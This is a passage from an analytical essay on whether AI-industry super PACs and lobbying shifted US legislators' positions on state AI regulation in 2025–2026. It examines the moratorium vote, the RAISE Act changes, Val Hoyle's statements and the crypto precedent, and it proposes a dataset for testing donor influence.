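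After November, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. Wiener's victory partly supports that claim, because it puts the sponsor of SB 53 in Congress. But he didn't face the kind of campaign that Bores did, so his win offers only limited reassurance to legislators who worry about becoming the next target.

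## Whether legislators' AI positions followed the money

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The AI industry's main super PACs did not exist yet. One of them, Leading the Future, launched the following month. Legislators' positions up to that vote are therefore a baseline, and any influence the super PACs had should appear as a later change in those positions.

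### The 2025 moratorium

The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed it in the Senate. The ban's opponents included dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general, the House Freedom Caucus, dozens of Democrats in Congress and more than 140 civil society groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and offered the amendment that removed the ban.

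The 99 votes to remove the moratorium exaggerate the opposition to it, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Some of the other 98 might have accepted a shorter ban. Still, AI companies had supported the moratorium, and lobbying alone had not saved it. Jenkins (2025) reported in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* that three super PACs launched in August and September, two of them funded by Meta and the third part of Leading the Future. At that point, donors were responding to what legislators had already done.

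### Preemption after the super PACs appeared

Republicans in Congress have tried and failed several times to override state AI laws, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The White House joined the effort.

| Date | Attempt after the 99–1 vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | The White House tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill | Congress left it out |
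| December 2025 | President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws | The order could not repeal them |
| March 2026 | The White House sent Congress a framework for overriding burdensome state laws | Congress did not enact it before the election |
| June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft with a three-year limit on state laws | Still undecided at the election |

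Leading the Future supported the defense bill attempt. Its nonprofit arm also ran ads aimed at policymakers that November, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The attempt's failure shows that the network could not get what it wanted immediately. It is weaker evidence about whether threats sway legislators, because they have little reason to fear a group until it has attacked someone, and Leading the Future had hardly begun to do so.

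By the summer of 2026 the argument had shifted to what Congress should offer in exchange for preemption. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, saw bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing," which leaves room for a deal. Neither Public First nor Leading the Future ruled out a deal. Both networks can therefore support a legislator's call for a "federal framework," so the phrase alone is poor evidence that the legislator has changed sides.

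Congress held few votes that could show whether money changed members' positions on AI. Members introduced hundreds of AI bills, but Republican leaders showed little interest in federal regulation and the bills languished, The Texas Tribune reported in April. The bills that advanced mostly concerned children. In March the Senate unanimously passed a privacy bill for minors that included some AI provisions, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. A Senate committee later unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley to restrict minors' use of chatbots. Some senators who voted for it had reservations, the Miami Herald reported, and Alex Padilla of California wanted to keep refining it. Unanimous votes cannot show whether donors influenced anyone, because members with AI money voted the same way as those without it.

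In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring AI companies to maintain a "kill switch." Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Kennedy thought passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms, and probably in the session after them too. Congress passed neither preemption nor safety rules before the election, so the record of members' positions in 2026 is mainly statements, bill sponsorships and drafts.

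### The changes to the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case of an AI bill moving toward the industry's position after the super PACs appeared. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed lawmakers to weaken it and signed it in December after they agreed. The changes softened the reporting requirements and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Leading the Future accepted the final law, CNBC reported, but still opposed Alex Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version.

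The timing is consistent with a threat. Jenkins reports that when Leading the Future launched in August, it named New York as one of the first four states where it would operate. In November it made Bores its top target. Hochul, who faced reelection in 2026, was negotiating at the time.

But there were other reasons to weaken the bill. California had enacted SB 53 in September, and the changes brought New York's law closer to it, which might appeal to a governor worried about companies facing two sets of rules. AI companies were lobbying, and the White House was attacking state AI laws. A governor can also use the threat of a veto to extract concessions from legislators who don't fear the industry. Neither Hochul nor any legislator has publicly attributed any of the changes to a super PAC. The super PACs may have affected how far Hochul pushed, but the only evidence that they did is the timing.

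### Advice to keep quiet

The best direct evidence of a threat effect comes from Democratic campaigns. In April 2026, the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms* reported that senior party consultants had advised candidates not to antagonize pro-AI groups. Party strategists and people close to four campaigns confirmed this anonymously. The consultants gave the advice even though the party's internal polls showed wide support for tougher AI rules.

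Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser who heads policy at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, described a "chilling effect" on campaigns. He said candidates had little to gain by risking $20 million of hostile spending, and that it would often be "easier to say nothing." Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who was raising money for Democrats around the country, also said corporate money had a chilling effect in both parties. Democrats worried about AI super PACs pointed to Fairshake's campaign against Sherrod Brown in 2024.

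These accounts match the threat model, in which a group gets compliance from people it never attacks. They came from several people with firsthand knowledge, some of whom had an interest in keeping such advice quiet. But nobody in the article named a legislator who had dropped a bill or changed a vote. The advice was about what to say in a campaign, and a candidate who stays silent about AI while campaigning may still vote for strict rules in office. The newspaper found only a handful of Democrats who had made AI central to their campaigns, but some of the others probably had better issues to run on.

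Consultants also disagreed about whether the fear made sense. Alyssa Cass, who worked for Bores, called it "a culture of fear that is divorced from the reality on the ground." Cooper Teboe, a strategist for Representative Ro Khanna of California, thought criticizing AI was about the best political fight available. Both spoke before Bores lost.

### Val Hoyle's statements

Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, is the best-documented case of a sitting legislator who changed her public wording about an AI super PAC. In 2025 she called the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill "outrageous" and a "Big Tech backroom deal." In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed her and fellow House Democrats Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026).

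Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that Hoyle first told the publication AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people." Her spokesperson said she had not sought the endorsement and did not actively seek support from groups that failed to "advance the common good." Shortly after Transformer asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle's office sent a new statement, which it then revised several times. She now called for "a broad federal framework" and said she refused to ignore industry. In the latest version, she said the network had endorsed her because it was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation." Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, had used nearly the same phrase when he announced the endorsements.

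By then Think Big, the network's Democratic super PAC, had reported spending $292,419 to support her. It is unknown whether anyone from the network contacted her between the two statements. Public opinion and party leaders' positions had not shifted in the meantime, so they don't easily explain the change. Most likely, she didn't want to offend a group that was helping her and could turn against her.

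Her tone changed more than her policy. She did not say that Congress should override state laws, and a federal framework can leave them in place. Her revised statement will look like a first step toward preemption if she votes for it in the next Congress, but if she votes against it, the network's spending will have achieved little beyond a more polite tone.

### Questionnaires and candidates without a record

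Both networks asked candidates for their positions before deciding whom to support. Public First Action's questionnaire covered transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state rules, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The group sent it to candidates for Congress, governor and state attorney general. Build American AI, the nonprofit that Leading the Future funds, had its own questionnaire, which Hoyle filled in before her endorsement.

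A questionnaire helps a group find candidates who already agree with it. It can also influence candidates who have not thought much about the subject, because they have to choose a position knowing that a group with millions to spend is waiting for their answer. Studies that begin when the money arrives would miss that influence. Neither network appears to have published the candidates' answers.

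In Texas, it is hard to tell whether the money changed candidates' positions or went to candidates who already agreed. When Public First's super PACs backed Democrat Colin Allred and Republican Alex Mealer in their March primaries, neither had much of a public record on AI, Transformer reported, although Public First said both had expressed strong views in private. By April 1, a chatbot on Allred's campaign site listed among his priorities a federal framework that would not preempt state rules, which was close to Public First's position. Allred became publicly identified with that position after the support began, but he may have held it all along.

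Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and would help write President Trump's AI framework into law, even though a safety-aligned super PAC had spent about $234,000 supporting her. Her position is easier to explain as agreement with her party's president than as a result of her outside support.

Some of the Republicans backed by Leading the Future's American Mission also mentioned AI on their websites. Jessica Steinmann promised to cut regulation to keep the United States ahead of China. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the super PACs' strategy was to elect "kindred spirits." Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center expected policymakers in general to listen to the industry and perhaps fear angering it. Both can be right, since a group can back candidates who already agree with it in open primaries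 and also make sitting legislators afraid to oppose it. The Texas evidence mostly supports Roberts, because the network's position closely matched Trump's and these candidates had little reason to resist either.

Money also followed positions when the groups backed established politicians. Public First Action ran ads praising Blackburn for bills she had already written, and its Republican super PAC ran ads supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, who wanted to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. In March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was exploring a bill that would exempt companies from stricter state laws if they met safety standards set by a bipartisan body. Leading the Future endorsed him in April. His office told San José Spotlight that he supported preempting state laws only if federal rules on transparency, child safety and risk management came first.

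### Refusing AI money

Other politicians tried to benefit from opposing AI money. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York pledged not to take any and warned that Democrats who did would "lose authority and trust," the Financial Times reported. Hawley urged Republicans to refuse help from pro-AI super PACs, according to AI Directory's summary of an interview with him. Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois state house, said he didn't want support from a PAC funded by Meta.

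In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, kept pushing an AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it. He attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state senate and won his primary in June, Axios reported. Safety-aligned money could also be a liability. Opponents criticized Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Scott Wiener in San Francisco over Public First's support for them.

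Outside pressure to reject an endorsement had less visible effect. In April 2026, Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) announced a letter from 14 organizations to House Democrats including Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. Liccardo did not answer when San José Spotlight asked whether he would reject the endorsement. In May, Transformer wrote that Hoyle would have been the first to distance herself publicly from Leading the Future, so none of the five had done so by then.

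Under the law, a candidate can return a capped donation but cannot refuse an ad that a super PAC buys independently. The No Big Tech Money pledge lasts for life and gives signers a week to return a prohibited contribution. A signer who keeps it may still benefit from millions of dollars in super PAC spending, and can only disown it. To address this problem in the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that whichever of them benefited from an outside ad would give half its cost to charity. Such an agreement works only if every serious candidate signs it. In 2026, donors and activists called on Democrats to adopt a People's Pledge against outside money in their primaries (The American Prospect, 2026).

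Legislators who refuse capped corporate PAC money may have to spend more time raising money from individuals. In NOTUS's *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026), one House Democrat who had sworn off corporate PACs described choosing between committee work and meetings with individual donors. Replacing a company PAC's $10,000 takes at least two people who can give $7,000, or many more who give less. The pledge may therefore bring members into closer contact with well-paid professionals, including AI company employees.

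### The crypto precedent

Supporters of the threat theory usually cite crypto. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and in July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against the dollar. CNBC presented the law as the result of that spending, but the votes are less conclusive evidence of this.

| Vote | Result | Democrats in favor |
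|---|---|---|
| House, rules for crypto markets, May 2024 | 279–136 | 71 |
| Senate, GENIUS Act, June 2025 | 68–30 | 18 |
| House, GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 308–122 | 102 |
| House, rules for crypto markets, July 2025 | 294–134 | 78 |

The House voted on one market bill before Brown's defeat and the other after it. The bills differed in detail, but both would have given the industry much of the legal framework it wanted. Support rose from 71 Democrats to 78, or from about 33 percent of the caucus to 37 percent, partly because new members replaced old ones. Even if Brown's defeat frightened House Democrats, it changed few of their votes on this subject. The threat of similar attacks could have influenced them earlier, however, since Fairshake had already attacked Katie Porter before the first vote.

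The Senate is a better place to look for an effect, because Brown, who was skeptical of crypto bills, had chaired the committee that handled them. His defeat removed an obstacle, but Republicans won the Senate majority in 2024 and would have controlled the committee even if he had kept his seat.

Fairshake also spent about $10 million each to help elect Democratic senators Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who both voted for the GENIUS Act. Gallego first joined eight other Democrats in refusing to advance the bill until its sponsors changed the text, so Fairshake's help did not make him vote for whatever the industry wanted. Kelly, the senator who described a chilling effect, voted against the bill.

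No known study compares members' votes after 2024 with their positions before the crypto super PAC Fairshake existed. Without that comparison, we can't tell why the crypto law passed. Members may have feared Fairshake's spending, or the law may have passed because the president wanted it, Republicans controlled Congress, and some Democrats had already supported crypto legislation. AI companies face a harder task because most voters ignored crypto, while a legislator who weakens AI rules now risks an attack ad about it.

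### Lobbying

OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025. They were the four largest spenders in the figures Michigan Public reported from an Issue One review. Leading the Future spent less than that on congressional races in the whole election cycle. The companies' total includes lobbying on other issues, such as antitrust, taxes and chip exports, so the amount spent on AI rules is smaller and unknown.

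The AI developers were newer to lobbying. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on it in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier and nearly eight times what its employee-funded PAC had given candidates by December. OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending over the same period, to $1.02 million. Both companies were also expanding in Washington. Hawley, a critic of the industry, called its influence in Congress "quite significant," according to Quartz.

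Lobbying plausibly explains the wording of bills, where Hall and Deardorff would expect it to matter most. It explains the large votes poorly, because the industry's lobbyists were already at work when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against them.

### Party leaders and the White House

Leaders decide which AI bills reach the floor, and in this Congress they let few through. A Republican who wanted strict rules could sponsor a bill, as Hawley did, but could not force a vote on it. The leaders' control of the floor could by itself produce the inaction that critics blame on donors.

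House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries influenced the Democrats' position by choosing who would lead the party's AI commission. The co-chairs included Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee, and advocacy groups complained that the commission's leaders had close ties to big technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Public First helped Foushee through her primary, but only after she had received the commission post, as The Nation (2026) stressed. Both networks courted Gottheimer, with Leading the Future endorsing him and Public First Action running an ad praising him. Jeffries had picked these members before either network helped them, so the networks were behaving like donors who want access to whoever will write the bill.

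Trump's demand for a single national standard is enough to explain why many Republican candidates adopted it, but not why other Republicans refused. Hawley opposed Cruz's efforts to block state AI laws and introduced bills that would require companies to disclose layoffs caused by AI and bar them from training models on copyrighted works. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) reported that conversations with parents had hardened his view. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* attributed the committee's unanimous vote to testimony from families who said chatbots had pushed their children to harm themselves. Those parents gave legislators a reason to act that had nothing to do with campaign money and was easy to understand without a lobbyist's help.

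### Public opinion

AI quickly became a voting issue. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to Gage. Voters also rejected data centers in local ballot measures. Transformer reported in May that Blue Rose Research, a political consultancy, had found AI rising among voters' priorities faster than any other issue it tracked.

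These results give legislators a strong reason to be seen opposing AI companies, but they don't show clearly which policies voters want. The exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on incident reports for frontier models. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interpreted local opposition as a sign of wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. If so, the ballot measures partly reflect attitudes to AI in general, but they still don't show whether voters care which level of government regulates it.

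Public opinion explains what legislators emphasized better than it explains what they enacted. Democrats' own polling showed that most voters wanted tougher AI rules in the spring, yet candidates were advised to keep quiet and Congress passed no such rules. Money may have helped hold legislators back, but so did the Senate's 60-vote threshold and House leaders who wanted preemption first.

### Which positions can be traced to which money

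The table sorts the main episodes by the evidence for each source of influence.

| Conduct | Capped donations | Super PACs | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote against the moratorium, July 2025 | No evidence | Ruled out for Leading the Future, which did not exist yet | Opposition from states and both parties |
| RAISE Act changes, late 2025 | No evidence | Possible, from timing alone | California's law, lobbying and federal pressure |
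| Hawley's AI bills | No evidence | No evidence | His own views and parents' testimony |
| Democratic candidates' silence on AI, spring 2026 | No evidence | Likely for some, from anonymous accounts | Other issues, for the rest |
| Hoyle's revised statements, May 2026 | No evidence | Likely, from dated statements | None as good |
| Congress's failure to pass preemption or safety rules | No evidence | Weak | Party leaders and the 60-vote threshold |

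The second column is empty partly because capped donations should have their effect inside the offices of legislators who already agree with the donors. Bores and Wiener wrote their state laws before AI company employees financed their campaigns for Congress, so those donations rewarded positions they already held. If a donor's $3,500 helps a sympathetic member's office notice a loophole in a draft, nobody outside the office will see it happen. Super PACs' influence is easier to see because they spend in public and reporters ask candidates about them.

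### A dataset that would test it

A proper test would follow all 535 members of Congress from January 2025, before the main AI super PACs existed, through at least the end of 2027. It would record each member's votes, cosponsorships, amendments, committee questions and public statements every month. Preemption, frontier safety rules, child safety and data centers need separate scores, because members such as Blackburn side with different camps on different subjects. The people scoring the statements should not know who funded the member.

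Much of the data on money already exists. FEC reports and Transformer's tracker list dated super PAC spending and donations by AI company employees, and Common Dreams described a tracker of candidates backed by the industry network, run by the advocacy group Demand Progress. The dataset would also need endorsement dates and, if the networks released them, questionnaire answers. To account for other explanations, it would include committee and leadership posts, Trump's endorsements, local polling and planned data centers. Lobbying is the hardest to add because federal reports list the bills a company lobbied on and the chamber it contacted, but not the individual members.

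The strongest test of whether super PAC threats change legislators' positions would compare members seeking reelection with members leaving Congress. A super PAC cannot threaten someone who will never run again with election spending, though it can still give that person information through lobbyists. Suppose 40 members of each group supported state AI laws in early 2025, and after the attacks on Bores, 8 of those seeking reelection and 2 of those retiring stopped defending the laws in public. The gap would be 15 percentage points. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 9 percent of the time, so researchers would want to add state legislators or senators whose terms run past 2028.

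Capped donations need a different test. Researchers could collect written requests from AI companies and safety groups and look for the same language in successive drafts of a bill, as Amy McKay did for health care. They would then check whether the members who offered that language had received donations from the group's employees or supporters, and whether those members had already favored the idea before the first donation. The Obernolte–Trahan draft and its successors would be a good place to start, because both camps have a stake in the wording of its limits on state laws.
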